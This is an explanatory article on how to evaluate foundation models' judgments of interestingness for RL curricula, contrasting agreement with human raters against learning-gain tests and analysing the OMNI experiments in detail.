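# Testing foundation models' interestingness scores against human raters and agents' learning gains

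## What an interestingness score is and the two ways to test one

An interestingness score is a foundation model's judgment of how interesting a task, state, problem or idea is, given as a rating or a simple yes or no. Foundation models, such as GPT-4, are large neural networks trained on very broad data, much of it text from the internet, and used for many purposes. Some machine-learning systems use interestingness scores to decide what a learning agent practises next. In such a system, the foundation model and its prompt together make up the *model of interestingness*.

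### Choosing what to practise

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that acts in an environment, usually a game or a simulation, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, a number that the environment returns. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that such an agent has to work out what data to collect as well as how to learn from the data it has. The data it collects depends largely on which tasks it attempts.

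A task is a goal plus a way to check whether the agent reached it. The experiments in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) take place in a game called Craftax, and their goals include holding at least 64 wood and placing a furnace. The agent gets a reward of one for reaching the goal and zero otherwise. Such a list could grow endlessly by adding goals of 65 wood, 66 wood and so on, but an agent that can gather 64 gains next to nothing from practising 65.

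The agent needs a curriculum, the rule that decides which tasks it trains on and how often. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes curriculum learning as an indirect form of exploration, because it changes which problems the agent meets without changing how the agent chooses actions. The simplest curriculum is uniform sampling, which picks every task with equal probability. It is a fair control but a poor way to train the agent, since most tasks in a large pool are either far too hard for the agent or already easy.

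Learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task, is a better signal. If the rate has just climbed from 10% to 30%, the agent can evidently learn the task now. If it has stayed at 0% or 100% for a long time, training time is probably better spent elsewhere. But trivial variants of a task show progress too. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) introduced models of interestingness as a filter on learning progress. It gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations, which are all learnable but almost never worth learning.

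A novelty-only curriculum prefers the tasks or states that differ most from earlier ones by some fixed measure, without judging whether they are worthwhile. In novelty search, the measure is often the distance from a new event to its nearest neighbour among past events. An agent can exploit such a measure by producing endless results that differ superficially but have no value. Agents that set their own goals can also choose them in other ways; *MAGELLAN* (2025) lists intermediate difficulty alongside novelty and learning progress.

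In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) deliberately produced a failure of this kind using a measure closely related to novelty. They gave agents a curiosity reward for reaching situations that the agents predicted badly. The agents had to explore a maze of nine rooms with a goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents rewarded only at the goal never found it, while those that also received the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The experimenters then added a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. No amount of practice makes a random channel predictable, so agents could keep earning curiosity reward by changing channels. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, given long enough.

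Rewarding *improvement* in prediction, rather than error, ought to fix this, and it helps, but not reliably. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that rewarding raw prediction error failed completely in a noisy test world. Rewarding the one-step drop in error worked better, but those runs finished with a mean error of 2.94, against 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. The margins around the two figures overlap, so they support little more than the conclusion that this reward did no better than random movement.

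### Why researchers turned to foundation models

Each of these formulas fixes in advance what counts as worth exploring, and each has a loophole. Zhang and colleagues proposed using a foundation model instead of a formula. They reasoned that people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on large amounts of human text has already learned the notion, including the parts nobody can define. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) states without qualification that foundation models capture human notions of interestingness, and cites Zhang and colleagues for it. Only a comparison of the models' judgments with people's can settle that claim.

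In an invented example, an agent works in a simulated carpentry shop. A foundation model receives a prompt stating that the agent wants to learn as many different skills as possible and can already drive one nail into a board. The prompt lists four tasks for the model to label True (interesting) or False (boring). The model returns False for driving two nails into a board and sorting a box of screws by length, and True for sawing a board in half and building a wooden clock. The curriculum then devotes nearly all the training time to sawing and clock-making.

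Real systems differ in what they feed the model. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) gave a video model recordings of a team of agents playing battles from the strategy game StarCraft, along with the win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and prompted it to recommend the next interesting task. One episode, which they picked as an illustration, shows what a judge of this sort might add. A team had built a clear advantage in numbers but then lost to a single remaining enemy, and its win rate stood at 0%. A rule that looks only at changes in the win rate would have had no change to detect. The video model recommended more training on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

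Zhang and colleagues rightly expect the loopholes to remain. They cite Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and expect any model of interestingness to show pathologies once a system optimises against it. Interestingness scores therefore need to be tested.

### Agreement tests and learning tests

In an agreement test, experimenters have people rate a set of items, prompt a model to rate the same items, and compute how well the two sets of ratings match. *A Matter of Interest* (2025), for example, does this with mathematics problems and measures how much of the variation in people's average ratings a model's average ratings account for. The test takes little compute because it doesn't require training an agent.

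A learning test compares what agents learn with and without the model's scores, keeping the kind of agent, learning algorithm, amount of practice and final test tasks the same. The version without the scores might choose tasks by uniform sampling, learning progress or novelty alone. A learning test takes much more computation than a comparison with human ratings. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, note that finding out how much progress a single task yields can take an entire training phase. The experimenters must also decide what counts as having learned. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* runs its comparison both for one target task and for a set of equally weighted tasks, and a score could easily help with one goal and not the other.

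Holding all else equal is hard. The usual method is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributes, so the choice of part determines what the experiment can show. Pantè and colleagues removed the videos and kept the text, and found that the full system produced better curricula. This is good evidence that the videos help, but little evidence about interestingness, because the text-only version still relies on a model's recommendation. Their system also beat methods that rank tasks by a numerical estimate of what the agent could learn. That comparison changed the whole selection method at once, so the gain could come from the videos, the model's general knowledge of the game, or its judgment of what is interesting.

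### How a score can pass one test and fail the other

In the carpentry shop example, suppose people rate the four tasks from 1 to 10, and anything above 5 counts as interesting. Suppose also that someone has measured how many new skills the agent learns from a full training run on each task. Score A is the set of verdicts above, and Score B comes from another model.

| Task | People's mean rating | New skills from a full run | Score A | Score B |
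|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive two nails into a board | 2 | 0 | False | False |
| Saw a board in half | 6 | 4 | True | True |
| Sort screws by length | 3 | 6 | False | True |
| Build a wooden clock | 9 | 0 | True | False |

People find sorting screws boring, but it teaches the agent to grip small objects and compare lengths, skills it can use in other jobs. The clock fascinates people, but the agent never manages to build it, so it gets no reward to learn from.

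Score A matches people's judgments on all four tasks. Score B matches them on two, which is chance level. Suppose each agent divides its time equally among the tasks its score marks True, and that gains are proportional to time spent. The agent that follows Score A gains half of 4 plus half of 0, or 2 new skills, which is fewer than the 2.5 it would gain by sampling all four tasks uniformly. The agent that follows Score B gains 5, twice as many as with uniform sampling. The agreement test and the learning test therefore rank the two scores in opposite orders.

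A learning-progress curriculum would drop the clock, because its success rate never changes. Dividing time among the three remaining tasks gives about 3.3 skills. Adding Score A as a filter leaves only sawing, which gives 4. Score A therefore improves a learning-progress curriculum, even though it lost to uniform sampling when used alone. So whether a score passes a learning test depends on what the experimenters combined it with and what they compared it to.

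The made-up numbers show only that the split is possible. The best place to look for evidence that it happens is a neighbouring field. Developers often train language models on rewards from a second network, a reward model, which stands in for people's preferences among answers. They usually grade the reward model with what is effectively an agreement test, measuring its accuracy as the share of answer pairs that it ranks the way people do.

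Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a language model can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a much less accurate one. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers, but learning also depends on the *reward variance*, roughly how far apart the reward model scores the answers that the language model is likely to give. If $V$ is the average variance at the start of training, the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$. Two answers with rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 may be in the right order, but so small a difference provides almost no training signal. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this, and in some of them training with an imperfect reward model worked better than training with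 the true reward.

Similarly, a model of interestingness could rank a thousand tasks exactly as people would but rate them all between 6.9 and 7.1. A curriculum that sampled tasks in proportion to those ratings would be almost uniform in practice.

Some errors in a score also do no damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of reward models into harmful, benign and beneficial. An error on an answer that the language model hardly ever gives is benign. An undeservedly low reward for a mediocre answer can help if the language model gives that answer more often than the best one, because the low reward keeps training from stalling on the mediocre answer. By analogy, a model of interestingness that wrongly scored a passable task as boring might help an agent. But the theorems concern rewards for answers, under simplified assumptions about the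 learner, and nobody has proved the equivalent for the choice of tasks.

Agreement still has some value as a predictor. A reward model's accuracy on the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) strongly predicts how well it picks the best of several finished answers. For training, *RewardBench 2* found that it also matters whether the reward model and the language model come from the same lineage. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can suit one language model and not another. If interestingness scores behave the same way, an agreement test should be a decent guide where a system only picks from a finished list, and a weaker one where an agent has to learn from the picks. The result of a learning test would depend on both the score and the agent.

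Both tests face the difficulty that interest depends on who is asked and what they already know. Noba's *Knowledge Emotions*, a teaching text on the psychology of learning, holds that people find something interesting when it is new to them and they feel able to understand it; film experts found clips from a local festival more interesting, and less confusing, than novices did. Personality matters too. In *Aesthetic Emotions and Aesthetic People*, novelty raised interest more among people who score high on openness to experience. The judgments that predict interest also seem to change with the setting. Across four studies with 993 participants, *Comparing competing characterizations suggests there might be more than one type* (Dukes, Audrin and colleagues, 2024) found that feeling able to cope with an event helped predict interest among spectators leaving an ice-hockey match but not, after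 accounting for other judgments, among people leaving a cinema. Learning gains are no more stable as a standard, since a task that taught an agent a great deal last week may teach it nothing today, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that what a person would want to learn next is what yields progress for a machine. Neither test has an agreed right answer, because experimenters choose the raters in an agreement test and the agent and its final examination in a learning test.

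## OMNI: an interestingness filter against uniform and learning-progress sampling

Zhang and colleagues tested their system, OMNI, by counting the tasks that each agent learned. OMNI uses a learning-progress curriculum to give every task a weight, which sets how often the agent practises it. A foundation model then labels tasks interesting or boring, and OMNI cuts the weights of the boring ones almost to zero. Without the labels, OMNI is an ordinary learning-progress curriculum, so the researchers could measure what the labels add by removing them.

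### How OMNI measures learning progress

The learning-progress part comes from an earlier paper, *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021). The team wanted an agent to fetch any of 107 items on request in the video game Minecraft, and needed a reliable way to tell which items it was currently learning to fetch. Simply subtracting an old success rate from a new one is unreliable because each rate comes from a limited number of attempts and so contains noise. The difference is mostly noise if the two measurements are close together in time, and it misses recent changes if they are far apart.

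For success rates averaged over $n$ attempts and separated by a time $\Delta t$, Kanitscheider and colleagues showed that the expected squared error in the estimated rate of change is about

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n\,\Delta t^2}+\frac{1}{4}(\mu'')^2\,\Delta t^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single attempt, and $\mu''$ measures how sharply the learning curve bends. A wider gap shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, and the error is smallest at $\Delta t = \left(8\sigma^2/(n(\mu'')^2)\right)^{1/4}$. Since $\mu''$ isn't known in advance, this formula is only a rough guide. Kanitscheider and colleagues replaced the two measurements with two running averages, which use the agent's whole history with the task.

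OMNI keeps this method and adds a correction for luck. It tests the agent on the tasks at regular intervals, then goes through five steps for each task.

1. It compares the agent's success rate $p$ with the rate $p_r$ of a policy that acts at random, and computes $(p-p_r)/(1-p_r)$. The result is 0 for an agent that does no better than chance and 1 for an agent that never fails.
2. It moves a fast average, $p_{\text{fast}}$, part of the way towards this new figure. It then moves a slow average, $p_{\text{slow}}$, the same fraction of the way towards the fast one.
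3. It passes both averages through a reweighting function, $f(p)=\dfrac{(1-p_\theta)\,p}{p+p_\theta(1-2p)}$, with the parameter $p_\theta$ set to 0.1.
4. It takes the absolute difference, $|f(p_{\text{fast}})-f(p_{\text{slow}})|$, as the task's learning progress.
5. It turns learning progress into a sampling weight. The conversion favours the tasks that show the most progress, but levels off at the top so that one or two tasks can't take all the practice.

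The function $f$ stretches differences between low success rates and shrinks differences between high ones. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 becomes a rise from 0.50 to 0.69, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 becomes one from 0.93 to 0.95. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted an agent that could do many tasks passably, so they valued an improvement from 0.01% to 5% on a new task well above one from 95% to 99.99% on an old task. The stretching also makes the correction for luck important. Suppose random play completes a task about a tenth of the time. Without the correction, $f$ would turn a random fluctuation in the average from 0.08 to 0.12 into a rise from 0.44 to 0.55, which would be counted as learning progress.

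The *absolute* difference counts a falling success rate as much as a rising one. Kanitscheider and colleagues also tried a version that counted only rises, and its agent went through cycles of forgetting. For example, when the agent got better at collecting saplings, the curriculum assigned that task more often. The agent then spent more time above ground and improved at other surface tasks, which the curriculum also began to assign more often. Meanwhile, the agent almost completely forgot how to collect underground items. With the absolute difference, the curriculum brings a task back as soon as the agent starts to forget it.

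In an invented example, an agent is learning to collect two pieces of wood. Random play succeeds 20% of the time and the agent now succeeds 72% of the time, so the corrected rate is (0.72 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.65. We assume that at each update the fast average moves a tenth of the way towards the corrected rate, and the slow average moves a tenth of the way towards the fast one. The fast average rises from 0.15 to 0.20, and the slow average from 0.09 to about 0.10. The function $f$ turns these new values into 0.69 and 0.50, so the task's learning progress is 0.19. If the agent then stops improving, both averages will drift towards 0.65 and learning progress will fall to zero.

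Suppose the last step turns this 0.19 into a weight of 0.8 for collecting two pieces of wood, and gives a weight of 0.4 to making a wooden pickaxe, where the agent is progressing more slowly. A pure learning-progress curriculum would then assign the wood task twice as often as the pickaxe task.

### How OMNI sorts interesting tasks from boring ones

The foundation model classifies tasks based on what the agent can already do. OMNI starts by putting the task that the agent does best in the interesting set. It then prompts the model to identify which of the remaining tasks are boring for an agent with that skill, and puts those in the boring set. It repeats this with the agent's best unsorted task until it has sorted the whole list. It then multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and leaves the other weights unchanged.

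In the example, the agent is better at collecting one piece of wood than two, so OMNI considers the one-piece task first. The model labels collecting two pieces boring for an agent that can already collect one, and the weight of that task drops from 0.8 to 0.0008, while the pickaxe task keeps its weight of 0.4. The agent now practises making a pickaxe 500 times as often as collecting two pieces of wood, although it was progressing faster at collecting two pieces.

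If the model labels an impossible task interesting, little harm follows, because the agent makes no progress on the task and the task's sampling weight stays low. Wrongly labeling a task boring does more harm, because the agent then gets almost no practice on it, however quickly it was learning.

### Three sets of results

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with uniform sampling and with sampling by learning progress alone in three environments. Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. BabyAI is a grid world in which an agent follows short written instructions, and AI2-THOR is a simulated home in which an agent handles everyday objects.

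| Environment | Tasks counted | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | All 105 possible tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter | The 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | Tasks that the method itself had sampled | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI comes first in every row, but Crafter offers the cleanest comparison. Uniform sampling, learning progress and OMNI all chose from the same list of tasks there, and Zhang and colleagues trained agents from ten random seeds for 100 million steps. Their released code has a separate setting for each method, so the methods share a training program and differ in how they choose tasks.

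Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the Crafter experiment in *Syllabus*. They describe episodes in which the agent has 1,500 steps to complete as many tasks as it can, with at most 300 steps per task. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a task and −1 for running out of time, then gets a new task either way.

The task list includes 15 distinct achievements that Zhang and colleagues class as interesting, such as collecting coal, placing a table or making an iron pickaxe. They class 90 numerical repeats of these tasks, such as collecting eight pieces of coal, as boring. The other 1,024 tasks are impossible and stand in for the many tasks in a large pool that are far beyond the agent's present skill.

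Uniform sampling does poorly almost entirely because 91% of the tasks on the list are impossible, so the agent spends nine in ten attempts on tasks that can never earn it a reward. Sullivan and colleagues found that uniform sampling barely beat a random policy in their version. The gap between 4 tasks and 55 shows that a curriculum should avoid impossible tasks, which learning progress does without a foundation model.

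The repeats are the same kind of obstacle for learning-progress sampling. They are learnable, so it doesn't exclude them, and there are six for every interesting task. If the agent were progressing equally fast on all 105 possible tasks, only 14% of its practice would go to the fifteen interesting ones. A filter that labelled all ninety repeats boring would raise that share to more than 99%. The size of OMNI's lead therefore depends partly on the proportion of repeats, which Zhang and colleagues chose. If the list had contained no repeats, this filter would have had almost nothing to remove.

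OMNI's agents learned 82 of the 105 tasks, of which 14 were interesting and roughly 68 were boring. They hardly practised the boring tasks, yet learned more of them than agents trained with learning progress alone, which learned about 46. This answers much of the worry that it is circular to call fifteen tasks interesting, steer an agent towards them and then report that it learned more of them.

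The likely explanation is that skills transfer between tasks. An agent that can make a stone pickaxe can mine coal, and one that can mine a piece of coal can usually mine several. OMNI does not predict these effects. As *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* points out, methods of this type select individually valuable tasks without modelling how practice on one changes learning on the others. In Crafter, the distinct achievements happened to be the tasks that made the rest learnable, so interestingness was a good proxy for usefulness.

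### Who decided what was boring

Zhang and colleagues did not ask human raters which tasks were boring. They decided themselves that repeating a task with a different number was boring, built the task list around that decision, and included it in the prompt. In Crafter, they used GPT-3 as the foundation model and gave it a few-shot prompt, which includes solved examples for the model to imitate. The examples show an agent that has mastered a task and label the same task with a different number as boring. All the boring tasks in the list GPT-3 then had to sort were repeats of this kind.

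OMNI also trained agents with an oracle in place of GPT-3, to measure how much better a perfect judge would have done. The oracle was a handwritten rule for separating interesting tasks from boring ones. Agents trained with GPT-3 learned nearly as much as those trained with the oracle, so GPT-3's mistakes reduced learning only slightly.

However, the oracle was perfect only by its makers' definition. A near match with it means GPT-3 could apply a rule illustrated in its prompt. For the basic Crafter list, a few lines of code could do the same job by deleting the number from each task's name and checking whether the agent has already mastered a task with the same remaining words. Zhang and colleagues also tested OMNI with synonyms and compound tasks, where this shortcut would fail.

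The Crafter comparison is good evidence that agents learn more when a learning-progress curriculum stops drilling repeats of what they can already do. It also shows that a language model can do the filtering from task names and a few examples. But despite the system's full name, *Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness*, the comparison did not test whether GPT-3's judgments match what people find interesting. On this list they probably would, since few people would find an eighth piece of coal as interesting as the first. Tasks on which people hesitate or disagree would be a much better test of whether a model has learned a human notion of interestingness than a list that nearly everyone would sort the same way.

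Later work gives reasons not to take the match for granted. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports a mismatch in how the two choose goals. Herrmann and Schmidhuber question how well a language model can tell promising directions from dead ends in domains where humans have not yet developed intuitions. Crafter, by contrast, imitates one of the most popular video games ever made, so GPT-3's training text very likely included plenty of advice on what to do after collecting wood.

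GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now outdated, and their results don't set an upper limit on how well a current model could judge interestingness. A better model would not have made much difference on the basic Crafter list, though, because the oracle's results had already shown that there was little left to gain. OMNI's design leaves open questions about the choice of tasks and the source of the labels.

### A second team, and a different curriculum underneath

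Sullivan and colleagues reimplemented OMNI and the learning-progress curriculum for a software library. When they put these versions into the original Crafter training code, success rates matched those of the originals throughout training, although they report runs of 10 million steps rather than 100 million. This makes it unlikely that a quirk in the original curriculum code produced OMNI's lead. It is weaker evidence that the lead would hold for other agents or task lists, because they kept the same network and settings and essentially the same tasks.

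They also tried a simpler curriculum, which weights each task by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's current success rate. The weight is highest at a success rate of 50% and falls to zero for tasks that the agent always or never completes. Kanitscheider and colleagues had already argued against choosing tasks by intermediate success. In Minecraft, an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of episodes, even a perfect agent can't succeed more than 20% of the time. Once the agent reached that limit, learning progress would correctly drop to zero, but the $p(1-p)$ rule would still give the task a weight of 0.16, not far below the maximum of 0.25.

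In Crafter the simple rule nevertheless did significantly better than learning progress. Sullivan and colleagues then added OMNI's filter to two versions of the rule, one that sampled from all tasks in proportion to $p(1-p)$ and one that concentrated on the tasks with the highest values. They expected a further gain, but the filter didn't improve either version.

They don't explain why. A better curriculum may waste fewer attempts, which would leave fewer for a filter to save. Or the filter may have removed repeats that the agent could still have learned from. Either way, the rise from 55 tasks to 82 measures how much GPT-3's verdicts add to one particular curriculum. This experiment shows the same dependence as the carpentry shop example.

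Crafter may also suit curricula unusually well. Sullivan and colleagues note that success at one Crafter task gives the agent the tools and knowledge for the next, which is seldom true of harder problems. In Procgen, a collection of small video games with computer-generated levels, learning progress did no better than uniform sampling. In the dungeon game NetHack, it sped up early learning but led to lower final scores. Sullivan and colleagues could not try OMNI in either game, because their curricula chose among levels identified only by number. A language model has no basis for judging how interesting a level is from its number, so OMNI needs tasks that someone can describe in words.

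### BabyAI: the same order at a low level

In BabyAI, agents learned 8 tasks with OMNI, 4 with learning progress and 1 with uniform sampling. The three methods ranked in the same order in Crafter, which makes it less likely that OMNI's lead is peculiar to one game. But the list held 1,364 tasks, so even OMNI's agents learned only 0.6% of it. The result covers the first few skills an agent learns and can't show whether the filter would still help after the agent had mastered hundreds of tasks, when the model would have to compare each candidate with a long list of earlier successes. That later stage matters most for open-ended learning, where the agent is supposed to keep finding new things to do.

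### AI2-THOR: different tasks and different tests

AI2-THOR produced the most lopsided result, with 13 tasks learned under OMNI, 2 under learning progress and none under uniform sampling. It is also the weakest evidence about interestingness, because the methods' tasks came from different sources, whereas in Crafter all the methods chose from one fixed list. The two baselines drew random task descriptions, while GPT-4 wrote OMNI's tasks under instructions to make them learnable as well as interesting.

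A random description of a household task may be impossible or senseless. For example, combining words at random can produce "put a fridge in an apple" as well as "put an apple in a fridge". Basic knowledge of kitchens would be enough for GPT-4 to avoid the first. If many of the random descriptions were like this, agents trained with the baselines had little to learn from, because even learning-progress sampling can only select feasible tasks already in the pool.

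A second problem is that GPT-4 was asked for learnable tasks, so it could have raised the count just by writing easy ones. Its judgment of what is interesting might then have contributed nothing, or even lowered the count if it favoured elaborate tasks over simple ones. The figures don't show which happened, because no baseline received tasks that GPT-4 had written to be learnable but not interesting.

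The final test also differed between methods, because Zhang and colleagues tested each method only on tasks it had sampled. They counted a task as learned if, after 1 million steps of training, the agent succeeded at least 60% of the time. In AI2-THOR, an agent that had practised opening thirteen cupboards could therefore outscore one that had learned to cook two meals. Sullivan and colleagues point out that a curriculum judged on the tasks it chose during training can score higher by choosing easier ones. They instead test every agent on tasks drawn uniformly from a common pool.

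Zhang and colleagues departed from a fixed list because they wanted to show OMNI working where the supply of tasks is unlimited, and such a setting has no natural final test. They could still make the comparison fairer by pooling the tasks from all three methods and testing every agent on the whole pool. They could also have GPT-4 write the tasks for every method, so that only the choice among them differed, or run GPT-4 twice, asking first for learnable tasks and then for tasks both learnable and interesting. The difference between those two runs would measure what the request for interesting tasks adds. As it stands, the gap between 2 and 13 is good evidence that GPT-4 gave agents better tasks than a random generator did, but it provides very little evidence about why they were better.

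## OMNI's control experiments with synonyms, compound tasks and embedding novelty

Numerical repeats are the easiest boring tasks to recognise, so Zhang and colleagues ran three further experiments in Crafter with harder material. The first added synonyms, which describe an old task in new words. The second added compound tasks, which join separate tasks into one. The third removed the language model and filtered tasks by how much their descriptions differed. Each method had ten random seeds, and every run lasted 30 million steps, less than a third as long as the main Crafter runs. The task lists differ too, so the counts below are comparable only within a column.

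| Tasks learned | List with synonyms | List with compound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress alone | 302 | 67 |
| OMNI | 307 | 96 |
| Oracle | 389 | 101 |
| Share of the oracle's gain that OMNI achieved | 6% | 85% |

The last row shows gains over learning progress alone. The language model helped nearly as much as the experimenters' handwritten rule on compound tasks, but it added almost nothing on synonyms, even though its judgments there were sensible.

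### Synonyms: a sensible verdict for the wrong learner

Once the agent had mastered "collect wood", the language model labelled "gather wood" boring. Few people would disagree, since the two tasks are the same.

The agent didn't know what either word meant. It received each task as a *bag of words*, a list of numbers with one place for every word in the vocabulary. A place holds 1 if the description contains that word and 0 if it doesn't. With places for *collect*, *gather* and *wood*, in that order, "collect wood" is (1, 0, 1) and "gather wood" is (0, 1, 1). A standard way to compare such lists is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists with no words in common:

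$$\frac{(1,0,1)\cdot(0,1,1)}{\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{2}}=\frac{1}{2}$$

The similarity between "collect wood" and "collect stone" is also one half, so from its input alone, the agent had no more reason to connect collecting wood with gathering wood than with collecting stone.

Practising "collect wood" did little to help the agent learn "gather wood". A neural network learns by adjusting the weights on its inputs, but an input that is always zero provides no signal for adjusting its weights. The input for *gather* stayed at zero while the agent practised "collect wood", so its weights kept roughly the arbitrary values they started with. The familiar word *wood* may have helped, but the agent still had to practise the new phrase to learn it, and OMNI had just cut the weight it gave to that practice to a thousandth of normal.

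Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding to the prompt that the agent has no knowledge of language. The number of tasks learned rose from 307 to 393, four more than with the oracle, though that difference is probably noise. So the language model could infer what a learner without language needs, but nothing in the original prompt indicated that the agent was one.

The same judgment could be right for a different agent. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, the agent receives each goal through a pretrained text encoder, which represents sentences with similar meanings by similar numbers. That agent would probably respond to "gather wood" without much extra practice, and telling the model that the agent knows no language would make the curriculum worse. From the start, that method's prompt also describes the learner and its training. The synonym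 experiment is an unusually clear example of the mismatch between human and machine learners that Herrmann and Schmidhuber warn about.

A one-sentence fix may not carry over to another model, though. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested language models on pairs of research ideas, with novelty labels drawn from peer reviews. Plausible edits to the prompt changed a model's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, and an edit that helped one model could lower another's accuracy to below chance. Rating research ideas is much harder than sorting synonyms, but the result is a good reason to rerun the learning test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

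### How the experimenters found the fault

The problem was visible only in the comparison with the oracle, whose count of 389 showed that agents could have learned more than 80 further tasks. The counts for OMNI and for learning progress alone, 307 and 302, would have suggested that the filter did no harm and that there was little to gain on this list.

A test of agreement with human raters who considered synonyms boring would have given the original prompt a perfect score and the corrected prompt a lower one, even though the corrected prompt produced the better curriculum.

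The oracle worked because Zhang and colleagues had built both the task list and the agent, so they could write down the right rule. Nobody can write such a rule for a system without a fixed task list, and a similar fault there could go unnoticed for a long time. But OMNI regularly tests the agent on all tasks, including the boring ones, and those tests could have revealed the fault. If the model labels "gather wood" boring because the agent can already collect wood, the agent should succeed at "gather wood" when tested. A low success rate would contradict the reason for the label. This check would also flag some harmless cases, such as a repeated task that takes too long to finish, but it needs no oracle or raters.

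The severity of the fault depends on which tasks are counted. OMNI and the oracle tied at 66 on the tasks that Zhang and colleagues classed as interesting, so the whole gap of 82 comes from the tasks they classed as boring. Results for the interesting tasks alone would not have shown the fault.

The original verdict can still be defended. An agent that learns "gather wood" after "collect wood" can obey a new command but can't do anything new in the game. A final test that counted distinct behaviours might have scored OMNI and the oracle about equally, so the language model may have judged skills correctly even though it misjudged phrases. The defence is weaker if people will instruct the agent in their own words, since an agent that understands "collect" but ignores "gather" would be frustrating to use. Zhang and colleagues counted each description as a separate task, and by that standard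 the human-like verdict was a serious mistake, which they report only in an appendix.

### Compound tasks: the same judgment, this time useful

A compound task might ask the agent to collect wood and place a table. Compound tasks multiply faster than synonyms or repeats, because fifteen basic tasks can form 105 pairs and 455 triples. Many are learnable, so an agent on a learning-progress curriculum will spend time on them, even though it usually gains little from practising a combination when it can already do each part.

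With compound tasks on the list, agents learned 6 tasks under uniform sampling, 67 under learning progress, 96 under OMNI and 101 under the oracle. Deleting numbers from the task names doesn't help here, so this result is better evidence that the language model contributes something beyond simple text matching. The oracle is a handwritten rule and did slightly better, so the result doesn't show that only a language model could do the job. The advantage of the language model is that nobody has to foresee every kind of redundancy and write a rule for it.

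A human-like judgement of which tasks are redundant worked for compound tasks but failed for synonyms, probably because the agent reads instructions as a bag of words. The bag for "collect wood and place table" contains the words of its two parts, plus *and*. The agent has already practised with nearly all of these words, so its training on the parts can carry over to the whole. A synonym gives it a word it has never used. Both kinds of task look equally redundant to a person, who would expect the difference only if they knew how the agent processes instructions.

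### Replacing the language model with a measure of distance

The third experiment tested whether a simpler filter, based on novelty alone, could match OMNI. Zhang and colleagues used a sentence-embedding network, which turns each sentence into a long list of numbers that can be treated as a position in space, with similar meanings close together. They embedded the task descriptions and grouped them with OPTICS, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions and doesn't need the number of groups set in advance. They then used these groups in place of the language model, counting a task as boring if it shared a group with something the agent already did well.

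OPTICS works in four steps.

1. For each point $p$, it finds the *core distance*, which is the distance from $p$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. This is small where points are crowded.
2. It defines the *reachability distance* from $p$ to another point $o$ as $\max\big(\text{core}(p),\, d(p,o)\big)$, where $d(p,o)$ is the ordinary distance between them.
3. It starts at any point and keeps moving to the unvisited point with the smallest reachability distance from those it has visited, recording that distance each time.
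4. It reads the groups off the record. A run of small distances is a group, and a jump marks a gap between groups.

In an invented example, six task descriptions lie along a line, with three versions of collecting wood at 0, 1 and 2 and three versions of placing a table at 10, 11 and 12. With $k=1$ and a start at 0, OPTICS records distances of 1, 1, 8, 1 and 1. The jump to 8 separates the two groups. If the agent can collect one piece of wood, the filter marks the other two wood tasks as boring, as OMNI would.

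We add "collect wood and place table" at 6, halfway between the groups, because it resembles both. The record becomes 1, 1, 4, 4, 1, 1. The compound belongs to neither group, so a novelty filter classifies it as new and gives it full practice. But an agent that can already do both parts has almost nothing to learn from it.

Something like this probably explains the results. The embedding filter matched OMNI when the boring tasks were numerical repeats, but fell significantly behind when Zhang and colleagues added compound tasks to the list. They give significance tests and graphs for this experiment but no final counts, so the filter's shortfall can't be compared with the 96 and 101 above.

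A distance measure can detect a task that is boring because it closely resembles an old one, but it is less reliable at detecting a task that is boring because old skills already cover it. Changing the threshold doesn't necessarily help. With bag-of-words vectors, "collect wood and place table" has a cosine similarity of about 0.63 to "collect wood", and "make stone pickaxe" has a similarity of about 0.67 to "make wood pickaxe". Any threshold that rejects the compound task for being too similar to an old one therefore also rejects the stone pickaxe, which is one of the most useful things to learn next in Crafter.

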